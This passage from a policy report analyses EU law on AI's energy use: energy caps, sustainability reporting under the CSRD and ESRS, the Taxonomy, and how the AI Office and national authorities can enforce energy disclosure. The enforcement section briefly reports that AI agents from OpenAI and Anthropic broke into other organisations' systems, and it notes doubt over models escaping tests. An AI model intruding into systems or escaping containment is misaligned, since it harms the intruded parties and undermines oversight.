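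### Energy budgets, renewable duties and peak hours

Philipp Hacker's *Sustainable AI Regulation* (2024) argues that disclosure will not be enough and that limits are needed. It cites estimates that digital technology causes up to 3.9% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, compared with 2.5% for air travel. Hacker's proposals include a duty to design systems for sustainability, restrictions on training data, and caps on consumption, such as bringing AI into the ETS. For water, he would use the Water Framework Directive. He also suggests interpreting data protection law so that a person's right to have data erased may sometimes give way where honouring it would seriously conflict with sustainability.

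Bringing AI into the ETS directly would count the same emissions twice, because data centres mostly buy electricity for which power stations have already handed in allowances. Aviation did not raise this problem because airlines burn their own fuel. A cap on AI therefore makes more sense in units of energy, and Ebert and colleagues, including Hacker, describe such a scheme as a possible long-term measure. Companies that use particularly large amounts of energy for AI would each get an energy budget and could sell any unused part to companies that needed more. The total would stay fixed while companies decided among themselves where to save.

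This would limit electricity use in absolute terms, which no EU rule on AI or data centres now does. The objections are serious, though:

- **Cost.** While the ETS cap holds, an energy budget would cut no carbon, and companies would pay for a second limit on top of the first. The benefit would have to come from relieving grids, and a budget that companies can trade across Europe might let them concentrate their use in Dublin or Frankfurt. Budgets based on past consumption would also favour today's largest companies.
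- **Relocation.** If the budget covered only sites in the EU, developers could train elsewhere, where neither the budget nor the ETS applies. If it covered every model sold in the EU, officials would need reliable figures from data centres all over the world, and a rule for how much of a model's training to attribute to European customers.
- **Measurement.** Data centre meters do not separate AI from other computing, and a company short of budget would have every reason to call its AI something else. A budget for all computing would avoid this, but then hospital records would compete with video generators. Lenoir and colleagues see the same problem in an emergency: the directive treats digital services as a whole, so it offers no basis for deciding which to keep running if power is short.

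A duty to use renewable energy is easier to enforce because it applies to a building, not a type of computing. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023, requires data centres to cover 50% of their electricity with renewables, and 100% from January 2027. The 100% is calculated over a year, so operators can use certificates to meet it. Ebert et al. and Gupta et al. therefore want a stronger duty, requiring AI companies and data centre operators to create new renewable capacity to offset the demand they add. This would answer Irion's objection that data centres take clean power from others. It would cost far more than certificates, and small operators would probably have to buy power jointly to meet it. Under a fixed emissions cap, it would not reduce emissions directly, but it would keep the allowance price lower, which makes the cap easier to defend.

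Ebert and colleagues also suggest confining training and some inference, such as recreational uses, to hours when demand for electricity is low. Officials would then have to decide whether uses such as a student's chatbot conversation count as recreational. The amount of extra hardware needed depends heavily on how many hours the rule covers. If chips had to stop for four hours every day, a developer would need 20% more of them to do the same work, and making them would add emissions and use more materials. Stopping for the 22 hours or so a year when the grid is under most strain would require almost no extra hardware.

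Gupta and colleagues propose a milder way to reduce demand. AI platforms would have to let users default to the most energy-efficient model that can handle the input and output types they need, with advanced reasoning off until the user asks for it. Because reasoning uses so much more energy, even a modest shift away from it could save a lot. Such a rule could apply to any service sold in the EU, wherever its servers are, and checking that the setting exists would not require measuring a company's total consumption.

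## Company sustainability reports

A company's sustainability report should cover emissions from a training run in Texas or a chip factory in Taiwan, which the EU's carbon price does not cover. Under the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), in force since 2023, large companies publish a yearly account of their effects on the environment and society, including emissions by suppliers anywhere in the world. These reports are public, unlike the energy documentation that developers keep under the AI Act.

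### What a report contains

The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) set out what companies must report. The climate standard, ESRS E1, asks for total energy consumption and the share of renewables in it, as ClimatePartner's *ESRS E1* summarises. It also asks for greenhouse gas emissions in three "scopes":

- Scope 1 is what the company emits itself, for example from backup generators.
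- Scope 2 comes from generating the electricity and heat it buys.
- Scope 3 is everything else in its value chain, from the making of its servers to the use of its products.

According to Keslio's *ESRS E1 Climate Change*, the 2023 version of the standard requires separate location-based and market-based figures for scope 2, so a reader can see how much of a cloud company's low figure comes from contracts and certificates. Under a useful rule on targets in the revised version, a company that promises only to cut emissions per unit, such as per query, must also give the absolute amount, and it can't count emissions its products help others avoid.

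Companies have to report on climate only if it is "material", meaning that their effect on the climate, or its effect on their finances, is important enough (EFRAG's *ESRS E1* (2026)). A cloud company would struggle to argue that climate isn't material. An outside reviewer must then check the report, but only to the level of "limited assurance", which means stating that they found nothing to suggest a serious error. The EU has dropped the option of later requiring a check closer to a financial audit. Draft standards for these reviews are under consultation until January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (2026).

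The revised ESRS entered into force on 10 November 2026 and apply to financial years from 2027 (XBRL, *Revised ESRS become law*). The first mandatory reports under them are due in 2028 (Linklaters (2026)). The revised standards contain over 60% fewer mandatory entries. In *Revised EU sustainability reporting standards adopted*, Frank Bold complains that the Commission gave in to lobbying and weakened several requirements, including some on greenhouse gases, but welcomes that reports must still give a fair picture overall.

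### Who still has to report

The CSRD originally covered companies that met two of three criteria: 250 employees, a balance sheet of €25 million and a turnover of €50 million (JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*). The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), known as Omnibus I, raised the thresholds, which removed more than 80% of these companies, according to EY (2026). From the 2027 financial year, the CSRD covers only companies and groups with both a turnover above €450 million and more than 1,000 employees. The listed companies, banks and insurers that started reporting for the 2024 financial year continue to report until then, but governments may exempt those below the new thresholds for 2025 and 2026.

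From the 2028 financial year, a separate rule applies to groups with a parent outside the EU. They must publish a report if their EU turnover exceeded €450 million in each of the last two years and they have an EU subsidiary or branch with a turnover above €200 million. This rule has no employee threshold. An EU subsidiary that exceeds both of the ordinary thresholds must publish its own report from 2027, unless its parent's report covers it under equivalent standards.

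Some invented companies show how this works for AI:

| Company | Must it report? |
|---|---|
| European AI developer with a turnover of €600 million and 700 employees | No |
| American AI developer with the same EU turnover and staff, most of it through an Irish subsidiary | Yes, from 2028 |
| American AI developer that sells to Europeans online and has no EU subsidiary or branch | No, whatever its turnover |
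| American cloud company with a large Irish subsidiary | Yes, the subsidiary from 2027 and the whole group from 2028 |
| European colocation company with ten large data centres and 500 employees | No, though each site reports under the Energy Efficiency Directive |
| European bank with 20,000 employees that uses AI | Yes |
| European software firm with 300 employees that builds on other companies' models | No |

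The Commission must consider by April 2031 whether to include companies that sell in the EU without a subsidiary or branch.

The European Parliament and Council justify the cuts by citing a report on European competitiveness that called the reporting rules "a major source of regulatory burden". They argue that the largest companies have the largest effects and can best afford the cost. EFRAG, the body that advises the Commission on these standards, estimated that its simplified draft would cut companies' reporting costs by an average of 34%, or €3.7 billion between 2027 and 2031. It found the loss to readers of the reports hard to quantify.

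This argument is reasonable for most industries, since an engineering firm with 300 employees may spend a lot of money to report little more than the energy it uses for heating. It is much weaker for AI, because the criteria don't include electricity use, and headcount is a particularly poor substitute in an industry where a few hundred people can run computers that use as much power as a city. A threshold based on electricity use would have exempted the engineering firm but still covered the colocation company.

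### One tonne in four reports

Suppose a gas plant emits a tonne of carbon dioxide while powering servers in a cloud company's data centre. The servers run an AI developer's model, and a bank's employees use the model to summarise contracts. If all four companies have to report, the tonne appears four times:

| Company | Where the tonne appears |
|---|---|
| Power company | Scope 1 |
| Cloud company | Scope 2 |
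| AI developer | Scope 3, under services it buys |
| Bank | Scope 3, under services it buys |

The repetition is deliberate, because each of the four can help reduce the tonne, but nobody can add up the reports to get a total for AI. The emissions from making the servers are repeated in a similar way. They count towards the chip manufacturer's scopes 1 and 2, which it may never have to publish in Europe, and towards scope 3 in the other companies' reports.

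The tonne of emissions can also go unreported. If the cloud company has bought enough certificates, its market-based figure is zero, and a developer or bank that relies on that figure will report zero too. If the developer has only 700 employees and an EU parent, it publishes nothing, and the bank has to account for the tonne without the developer's data.

If a developer owns the servers it runs in rented data centre space, it will probably report their electricity under scope 2 instead of scope 3. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) lets companies use either financial or operational control to decide what counts as their own emissions. Two companies with the same arrangement may therefore report the same kind of emissions under different scopes.

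### Why the totals reveal little about AI

ESRS E1 does not require companies to break down their figures by model or service, so a cloud company's total combines AI with everything else it does, as a data centre's total does.

If a company only develops AI, its reported total should in theory be close to the footprint of its AI. But the energy figure covers only the company's own operations, so a developer that rents all its computing can report little more than the electricity for its offices. The emissions from its models would be in scope 3, along with those from business flights and new laptops.

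The bank has the hardest task, because it must estimate its share of the emissions from another company's servers. It might multiply its spending on AI by a database's figure for emissions per euro spent on IT services. If it spends €2 million a year and the figure is 0.1 kilograms (both numbers are invented), the result is 200 tonnes. It might instead count its prompts. If it sends a billion a year and each emits 0.03 grams, Google's figure for a median text prompt, the result is 30 tonnes. With the spending method, a price cut would appear to reduce emissions even if the bank used as much AI as before.

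Asking the supplier would be better, but Omnibus I does not require the supplier to answer. When a customer requests information for its sustainability report, suppliers with up to 1,000 employees may legally refuse to provide anything beyond a short voluntary standard. The bank may still ask for other purposes, such as managing its own risks, and it can make energy data a condition of the contract. A large bank may get the data from a small developer this way, but probably not from Microsoft. After its first three years of reporting, the bank may fill any gaps with estimates, and it will usually have to do so for AI.

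A bank's sustainability report may not mention AI at all. The companies a bank lends to usually emit far more than its computers do, and under the revised standards, companies "shall not" report immaterial information, with some exceptions.

Two other changes make it less likely that the reports will contain figures on particular models. The Commission can no longer adopt standards for individual industries, which could have required cloud companies to report AI figures. It may only issue guidance. Companies may also leave out technological information that qualifies as a trade secret. They must disclose that they have used this exemption, but they don't have to show that publication would harm them.

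### What companies using AI actually do

There is a little evidence on how these rules work in practice. Sampatsing, Vos and colleagues interviewed 11 people at 10 organisations in the Netherlands between April and June 2024 for *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?* (2025). The organisations included banks, consultancies, a chip company, a humanitarian charity and three tiny AI firms.

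All 11 knew that AI has an environmental cost, but nine gave efficiency as a main reason for adopting it, and the environment played no significant part in the decision. Only one, who was in charge of sustainable IT at a bank, said his company monitored the carbon footprint of its AI. Four others tracked the number of tokens their models processed, mostly to control costs. They could have converted these into a rough energy estimate but had not. Six reported no efforts to reduce the footprint, while others mentioned using smaller models, reusing earlier answers or simply not using AI where a dashboard would do.

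Five interviewees blamed the large technology companies for not telling customers how much energy their products use. One consultant described a gap between sustainability staff, who know what needs to change, and IT staff, who know how to change it. Without energy figures, people can also misjudge the footprint of AI. One interviewee thought a single prompt had the same footprint as a plastic bag, which is probably several hundred times too high, based on Google's later figure for text prompts.

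Ten of the 11 said the AI Act had not affected how they used AI. The CSRD had more influence. Seven worked for companies that had to comply with it, and six of those said their companies did. The head of sustainable IT was "quite happy" with the directive because it strengthened his department. But he was the only one of the six whose company monitored its AI emissions, so a company can evidently meet its reporting duties without knowing what its AI emits.

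The sample is too small to show how common any of this is, and Sampatsing and colleagues recruited it largely through their own contacts and those of Accenture, a consultancy that took part in the study. The interviews took place before the AI Act was in force and before companies had published their first CSRD reports, so they can't show what the rules achieve once they are established. Omnibus I would probably have changed little for this group, since the companies that had to report all had more than 10,000 employees and the small firms were already exempt.

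In October 2025, Le Goff found the reporting regime promising in theory and hoped that published figures would shift demand towards cleaner firms. He doubted that it would work, because the figures might be incomplete and the directive leaves sanctions to national law. The interviews support his doubt about completeness. Cuts adopted since his assessment have weakened the regime further.

### What remains of the due diligence directive

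The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, goes beyond reporting by requiring very large companies to look for serious harm to people and the environment in their own operations and supply chains, and to prevent or end it. Omnibus I raised its thresholds to 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover of €1.5 billion. For non-EU companies, the only general threshold is a turnover of €1.5 billion in the EU. The largest cloud companies are therefore likely to remain covered, while most European AI developers are far too small. Companies must comply from July 2029.

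A covered company first uses information it can reasonably obtain to work out where harm is most likely and most severe, then investigates those areas in depth. A cloud company might look at the mines that supply metals for its chips, or at a data centre that leaves a village short of drinking water. If a supplier does not improve, the company must suspend the relationship as a last resort, unless suspension would clearly do more harm. It may continue the relationship as long as it can reasonably expect its plan for improvement to succeed. This exception will probably matter a lot for advanced chips, because buyers can rarely get them from another supplier.

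Omnibus I removed the duty to adopt a climate transition plan, which was the part most relevant to AI's electricity use. It also removed the EU-wide rules on when companies are liable for damage, leaving liability to national law. Le Goff had already objected that the directive covered supply chains in general and did not address the energy used to train large models. The remaining rules could help with mining and pollution, but they give companies no clear reason to train smaller models.

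### When a data centre counts as green

The EU Taxonomy lists economic activities and the criteria each must meet to count as environmentally sustainable. Meeting the criteria is voluntary, but companies covered by the CSRD must publish what share of their turnover and spending meets them, and investors use the results to choose what to finance.

Under the 2021 criteria for data centres, the operator must follow all relevant "expected practices", such as those on airflow and cooling, in a voluntary European code of conduct on energy efficiency. An independent auditor must check this at least every three years. The cooling system may not use refrigerants with more than 675 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. The operator must also assess flood and heat risks, protect local water, use servers that meet the ecodesign rules, and plan for the reuse or recycling of old equipment.

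This covers more of the footprint than the rating label does because it includes hardware. But it sets no limit on power usage effectiveness or total consumption and does not require renewable electricity. A very large new site on a coal-heavy grid could qualify if it followed the code.

Since January 2026, companies have not had to assess activities that make up less than 10% of their turnover or spending, so a bank with its own data centres can usually leave them out. On 26 November the Commission adopted simpler criteria for the whole Taxonomy (European Commission's *Commission adopts amended criteria to simplify the EU taxonomy* (2026)). These do not apply yet, because Parliament and the Council can still object. Business Quarter's *European Commission simplifies sustainable investment criteria* (2026) lists manufacturing, construction and waste management among the industries affected,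 but it is unclear how much will change for data centres. Criteria based on the rating label's grades would be easier for investors to check than a long list of practices, though the grades don't limit total consumption either.

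## Whether the reporting duties can be enforced

The Taxonomy requires an independent audit of a data centre that claims to be green, but most of the energy figures that AI companies and data centres must record require no such audit. How far those figures can be trusted depends on who can demand them, who verifies them, what the penalty is for not complying and who can complain. These rules differ from law to law.

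| | Energy use of a general-purpose model | Data centre report | Company sustainability report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand the data | The AI Office | National governments | National authorities, though the report is public anyway |
| Who checks them | The AI Office, if it asks for them | National authorities, if they choose to | An outside reviewer, to a limited standard |
| Largest penalty | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Each country decides | Mostly, each country decides |
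| Who can complain | Anyone, to the AI Office | Anyone, to the national authority, or to the Commission about a government | Anyone, to the national authority |

### The AI Office's powers

Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office. Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101 set out its powers:

- It can request a provider's documentation, and any further information it needs to judge compliance (Article 91).
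- If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that may extend to the source code (Article 92).
- It can tell the provider to comply with Article 53, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
- It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request or gives misleading information (Article 101).

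The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

These powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The documentation duty had already applied for a year. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. More than 30 companies received a request. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September, but that seems to be the day the Commission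 confirmed the requests.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can be fined for answering a simple request incorrectly, but not for ignoring it. Article 101 of the AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, also allows fines for failing to reply.

*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes two sets of questions, one about safety and one about copyright and transparency. The second set was aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of the AI Office's voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data. Mätzler adds that the AI Office now expects providers to have their documentation ready. That documentation includes the energy figure, so the AI Office may have received some of these figures. However, none of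 these accounts mentions energy.

The best-known information requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that the questions were about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. In September, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a Commission spokesman had said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models. For energy, the claim of full enforcement was an exaggeration. As of early December, the Commission does not seem to have fined anyone under Article 101 or publicly pursued a missing energy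 figure.

Outsiders can also prompt the AI Office to act. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, describes three new channels: a complaint form open to anyone, one for companies that build on a model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel is the most likely to expose a false energy figure, because hardly anyone outside the company sees the meter readings. The same article reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in from a company blog post. The AI Office depends even more on companies' own accounts for energy use, since a break-in at least has a victim who may report it.

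National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems. The maximum fine for providers of these systems is also 3% or €15 million, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*. But the providers' documentation is due in December 2027 at the earliest. By March 2026, only eight governments had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for this supervision.

### A provider that leaves the energy entry blank

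Suppose a provider with a turnover of €10 billion released a model in 2026 that it had trained on a cloud company's servers. It leaves the energy entry blank and explains that the cloud company will not share the data. The maximum fine is 3% of €10 billion, or €300 million. (The €15 million alternative matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.)

At first nothing happens, because providers do not file their documentation anywhere. The AI Office finds the blank only if it requests the file.

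Under the Act, the provider's excuse for not giving a figure is weak, because the provider may estimate one from the computing resources used, as the Bundesnetzagentur also points out. The more natural reading of "may" is that the provider can choose how to arrive at a figure but not whether to give one, though it could argue that the word makes the estimate optional.

The provider also has the information it needs for an estimate. Say its invoices show that it rented 10,000 chips for 90 days, and the manufacturer rates each chip at 700 watts:

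- 10,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 21.6 million chip-hours
- 21.6 million chip-hours × 0.7 kilowatts ≈ 15 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

The electricity that the provider failed to record costs about €1.8 million at €120 per megawatt-hour, so the maximum fine is over 160 times its value. The actual fine would surely be much lower, because the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

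The Code of Practice excuses signatories that cannot estimate the figure because they lack information from a supplier. The Green Software Foundation, which promotes less energy-intensive software, thinks this exemption could undermine the whole duty. The provider in this example can make an estimate, so the exemption does not really cover it, even if it has signed the Code. The excuse would be more plausible if the cloud company rented out chips of its own design and kept their power rating secret.

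A voluntary code cannot override a regulation, so the AI Office could still insist on a figure. A fine would be harder to justify. The Commission and the national governments declared the Code adequate in August 2025, so a company that followed it could argue that any breach was neither intentional nor negligent. The Act also requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code when it sets a fine. Most likely, the AI Office will ask again, the provider will send the calculation above, and the case will end there.

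The AI Office would find it much harder to act against a provider that reports a low figure than against one that reports none. Annex XI requires "known or estimated" consumption and no binding method exists, so the provider can decide what to count. The 15 GWh figure covers only the chips. The whole building could use about 40 GWh, and the provider could defend reporting either number.

Officials can do a rough check, because Annex XI also requires the amount of computation used in training. Suppose the provider reports 3 × 10^25 operations, and each chip can do at most 10^15 a second. Chips in large training runs usually achieve 20% to 50% of their maximum.

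| Share of maximum speed achieved | Chip-hours needed | Energy used by the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41.7 million | 29 GWh |
| 40% | 20.8 million | 15 GWh |
| 50% | 16.7 million | 12 GWh |
| 100% (unattainable in practice) | 8.3 million | 6 GWh |

If the provider claimed 3 GWh, the AI Office could show that the number was practically impossible. If it claimed 12 GWh when the true figure was 20 GWh, the AI Office could not disprove the claim without a meter reading or an invoice. It can request those from the provider, but not from the cloud company, because Article 91 covers only providers of models. An evaluation under Article 92 would not help much either, because experts with access to the model could measure the energy it uses to answer a question, but not the energy used in a training run that ended months ago.

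### Lagodinsky's complaint

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP who had followed the AI Act through the legislative process, challenged the Code's exemption. On 29 July 2025, before the Commission had judged the Code adequate, he wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* that Lagodinsky called the exemption a last-minute addition that defied the legal text and wanted the Commission to fix it during its assessment of the Code.

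The Commission replied that it could only judge the Code as a whole and not amend it. It had no power to amend the Code, because independent experts drafted it. But Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office to assess whether a code covers the duties in Article 53, which is hard to do without looking at each duty. Under the same article, the AI Office must also encourage revisions where appropriate. The Commission could have called the Code adequate except on energy and asked the drafters to correct that entry.

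Lagodinsky then complained to the European Ombudsman, arguing that the exemption made the transparency duties unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). This slightly overstates the problem, since the AI Office can still ask any provider for an estimate. But he was right that the Code gives companies a defensible reason for not having one.

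The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, also asked how the Commission would decide whether to give the Code general validity across the EU, as Lagodinsky had suggested, according to the European Ombudsman. The Digital Omnibus on AI later abolished the Commission's power to do so, so this part of his complaint had no result. Anjinho closed the case on 8 October by only encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims, which is about the mildest result she can reach short of finding nothing wrong. The exemption is still in the Code.

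### National fines and infringement action

Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, national governments, not the Commission, are responsible for penalising data centre operators that fail to report. Their penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023, allows fines of up to €100,000, or €50,000 for some breaches. At €120 per megawatt-hour, a site that uses 100 GWh a year pays about €12 million for electricity, so even the higher fine is less than 1% of its annual bill. A large operator might prefer paying the fine to publishing figures it wants to keep private, though most companies comply with a clear legal duty without calculating the risk of a fine. Examples of any country fining an operator for a missing report are hard to find.

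If a government does not apply the directive, the Commission can start infringement proceedings. It first sends a formal notice, then a reasoned opinion, and can finally take the government to the Court of Justice. A country that loses and still does not comply may have to pay a lump sum or a daily fine. If a government misses the deadline for notifying the Commission of the national law that implements the directive, the Commission can ask for a fine the first time it goes to court. It did this in 2015, when it took Hungary and Greece to court over the previous version of the Energy Efficiency Directive.

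The Commission can easily prove that a country passed its law late, but poor reporting is harder to prove because a government can pass a good law and then do little about operators who ignore it. The five countries that supplied nothing in the first round would be obvious candidates for a case, but the Commission does not seem to have brought one over data centre reports. A case over secrecy would be awkward for the Commission, because its own 2024 regulation requires that secrecy.

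Anyone can complain to the Commission about a government, but the Court has long held that complainants can't force the Commission to open a case. The European Ombudsman is now investigating how the Commission handles such complaints, according to her office's *Ombudswoman opens own-initiative inquiry into Commission’s handling of infringement complaints* (2026), dated 3 December.

Campaigners have also used an international treaty, the Aarhus Convention. In late September 2026 the Dutch non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports filed a complaint under it. *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses the Commission of building a "wall of silence" around the sector and objects that the new label shows ratios instead of total consumption. The convention's compliance committee was due to decide in November whether to consider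 the complaint. The committee can't annul an EU regulation, but its findings have some influence. In 2017 it found that the EU gave environmental groups too little access to its courts, and in 2021 the EU changed its law.

The Commission's latest published totals cover 20.7 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Stanciuc, less than a third of what the IEA estimates EU data centres used a year earlier. Stanciuc also reports increases of 26% in electricity and 52% in water. Because so many operators are missing from the database, nobody can tell how much of these increases is real growth and how much comes from new sites joining it.

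### Penalties for company reports

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) works mostly by amending an older law, the Accounting Directive, and Article 51 of that law requires governments to set penalties and make sure that authorities enforce them. Le Goff's objection that the CSRD carries no sanctions of its own is therefore true but somewhat misleading. Board members are collectively responsible for the report. If a company listed on a stock exchange fails to publish its annual report, which includes the sustainability statement, EU law requires that the maximum fine national authorities can impose be at least €10 million or 5% of its turnover.

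Enforcement varies by country. German law, for example, caps fines at €50,000 for many reporting offences by unlisted companies. A directive also imposes no duties on companies until a government has written it into national law. Seventeen governments, including Germany's, missed the deadline for doing this with the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), and companies in those countries still had no new duties under it when the Commission sent the governments formal notices in September 2024.

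Even a strict authority could do little about missing AI figures, because the standards do not require companies to report on AI separately. It could punish a company for publishing nothing or for publishing a false total, but hardly for estimating its cloud emissions from its spending, since the rules permit estimates.

The rule for groups based outside the EU has an exception similar to the one in the Code. If the parent company withholds information, its European subsidiary can publish what it has and declare that the rest is missing. The declaration is at least public, so investors and journalists would see it, whereas only the AI Office would see a blank in a model's documentation.

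Consumer law also penalises false advertising. If a company tells the public that its chatbot uses hardly any energy and can't support the claim, consumer organisations and competitors can take it to court in most EU countries. This applies only to companies that make such claims, so a cautious lawyer would advise against making them.

### The case for a light touch

Revolve's *Energy Costs Remain Out of Sight in the AI Act* (2025) sets out the main arguments for keeping energy reporting loose, which are that stricter rules could slow innovation and burden small providers, and that energy belongs in separate laws, such as those on data centres. Using separate laws would be sensible if data centre reports showed how much energy AI uses, but they don't.

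Cost is a good argument against some reporting duties but not others. The estimate in the example required only an invoice and two multiplications, but metering every server and paying an auditor would be a noticeable expense for a developer with 20 employees. The law could accept estimates from small developers and require measured, audited figures only for models with systemic risk, which cost so much to train that an audit would add little to the total.

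Trade secrets are a reason not to publish certain figures, but they do not justify leaving an entry blank in a file that only the authorities can see and must keep confidential.

A better argument for restraint is that the AI Office has limited staff, and in its first months of enforcement it was dealing with AI agents that had broken into real organisations. Most people would want it to spend its time on that rather than on a missing energy figure. But adding a question about energy to a letter it is already sending takes almost no work. If it had asked all of the 30 or so companies for their energy entry in August, it would now know how many had left it blank.

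### What would make the duties enforceable

Several remedies need no new legislation.

| Remedy | What it would fix | New EU legislation? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding method for measuring a model's energy use | Blank entries and figures nobody can compare | No, a delegated act under the AI Act |
| Duty on cloud companies to give customers energy data | The excuse that the supplier won't share | Yes, though governments can act alone |
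| Audits of developers' energy figures | Careless or false numbers | Yes |
| Checks on data centre reports | Impossible values and missing sites | No, national authorities can do this now |
| Publication of each data centre's totals | Errors and omissions that officials miss | No, the Commission can amend its 2024 regulation |
| Publication of each model's energy use | The same, for models | Yes |
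| Right for environmental groups to sue AI companies over missing figures | Authorities that don't act | Yes |

A binding method would probably achieve the most for the least effort. The Commission has already begun the preparatory work with its study. A delegated act setting out the method would take precedence over the Code and could include default values for providers that lack data. Under the EU's carbon charge on imports, an importer without verified figures has to use default values that include a mark-up, which gives it a reason to get real ones. Similarly, a provider in the example might have to report its chips' rated consumption, multiplied by a generous factor for the rest of the server and the cooling. A lack of data from its cloud supplier would then no longer be an excuse, and a provider that disliked the result would press its supplier for measurements.

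This would reduce, but not remove, the need for a separate duty on cloud companies. Default values can't show which developers are efficient, and small developers can't make a large cloud company cooperate. Parliament and the Council are still negotiating the Cloud and AI Development Act and could add such a duty to it. Germany's version applies to data centre operators and their direct customers, so an EU rule would also have to cover developers whose cloud company rents the building. In the meantime, the Commission could publish model contract clauses, which need no legislation, but suppliers may refuse them.

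The Emissions Trading System is a useful precedent for audits. An accredited verifier checks each site's emissions every year, and an operator that hands in too few allowances pays more than €100 for every missing tonne and still owes the allowances. An auditor of AI training could compare the reported energy with invoices and meter records, as auditors already do with a company's accounts. Part of this work has already begun for data centres. The Energy Efficiency Directive requires companies that use more than 85 terajoules a year (about 24 GWh) to have an independently certified energy management system by October 2027. The certifiers will look at the same meters that the operator's annual report relies on, and a government could ask them to confirm the reported totals.

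Public access requires less work from regulators than any other check, because outsiders do the checking. It also has some legal support. In May 2026 the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, confirmed a finding of maladministration against the Commission for refusing to release a risk report by the social network X. She objected to its "general presumption of non-disclosure", according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*, because the Commission had not examined which parts of the report were sensitive. The same reasoning would apply to a request for a model's energy figure. But the Commission can release only documents it holds, so it has nothing to release unless the AI Office has requested the provider's file.

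Environmental groups already have more legal options than the table shows. Under the EU law that implements the Aarhus Convention, a recognised group can ask the Commission to review one of its own acts, and can go to court if the answer is unsatisfactory. The group must request the review within eight weeks, so it is too late to use this route against the 2024 confidentiality clause. For the September rating regulation, the eight weeks start no later than when the Commission publishes it in the Official Journal. Groups can also go to national courts. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that a German environmental group could challenge the approval of software in Volkswagen cars, even though German law gave it no right to. A group might use that ruling against an authority that lets data centres ignore their reporting duty, although an authority's inaction is usually harder to challenge than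 a decision.

Suing an AI company directly is more difficult. Consumer organisations can bring collective cases over breaches of the AI Act, but they have to show harm to consumers, and it is hard to see how a blank entry in a confidential file harms a chatbot's users. A new right for environmental groups to sue would avoid that problem, but it would not achieve much on its own, because the files are confidential and the groups would not see the blank entries.
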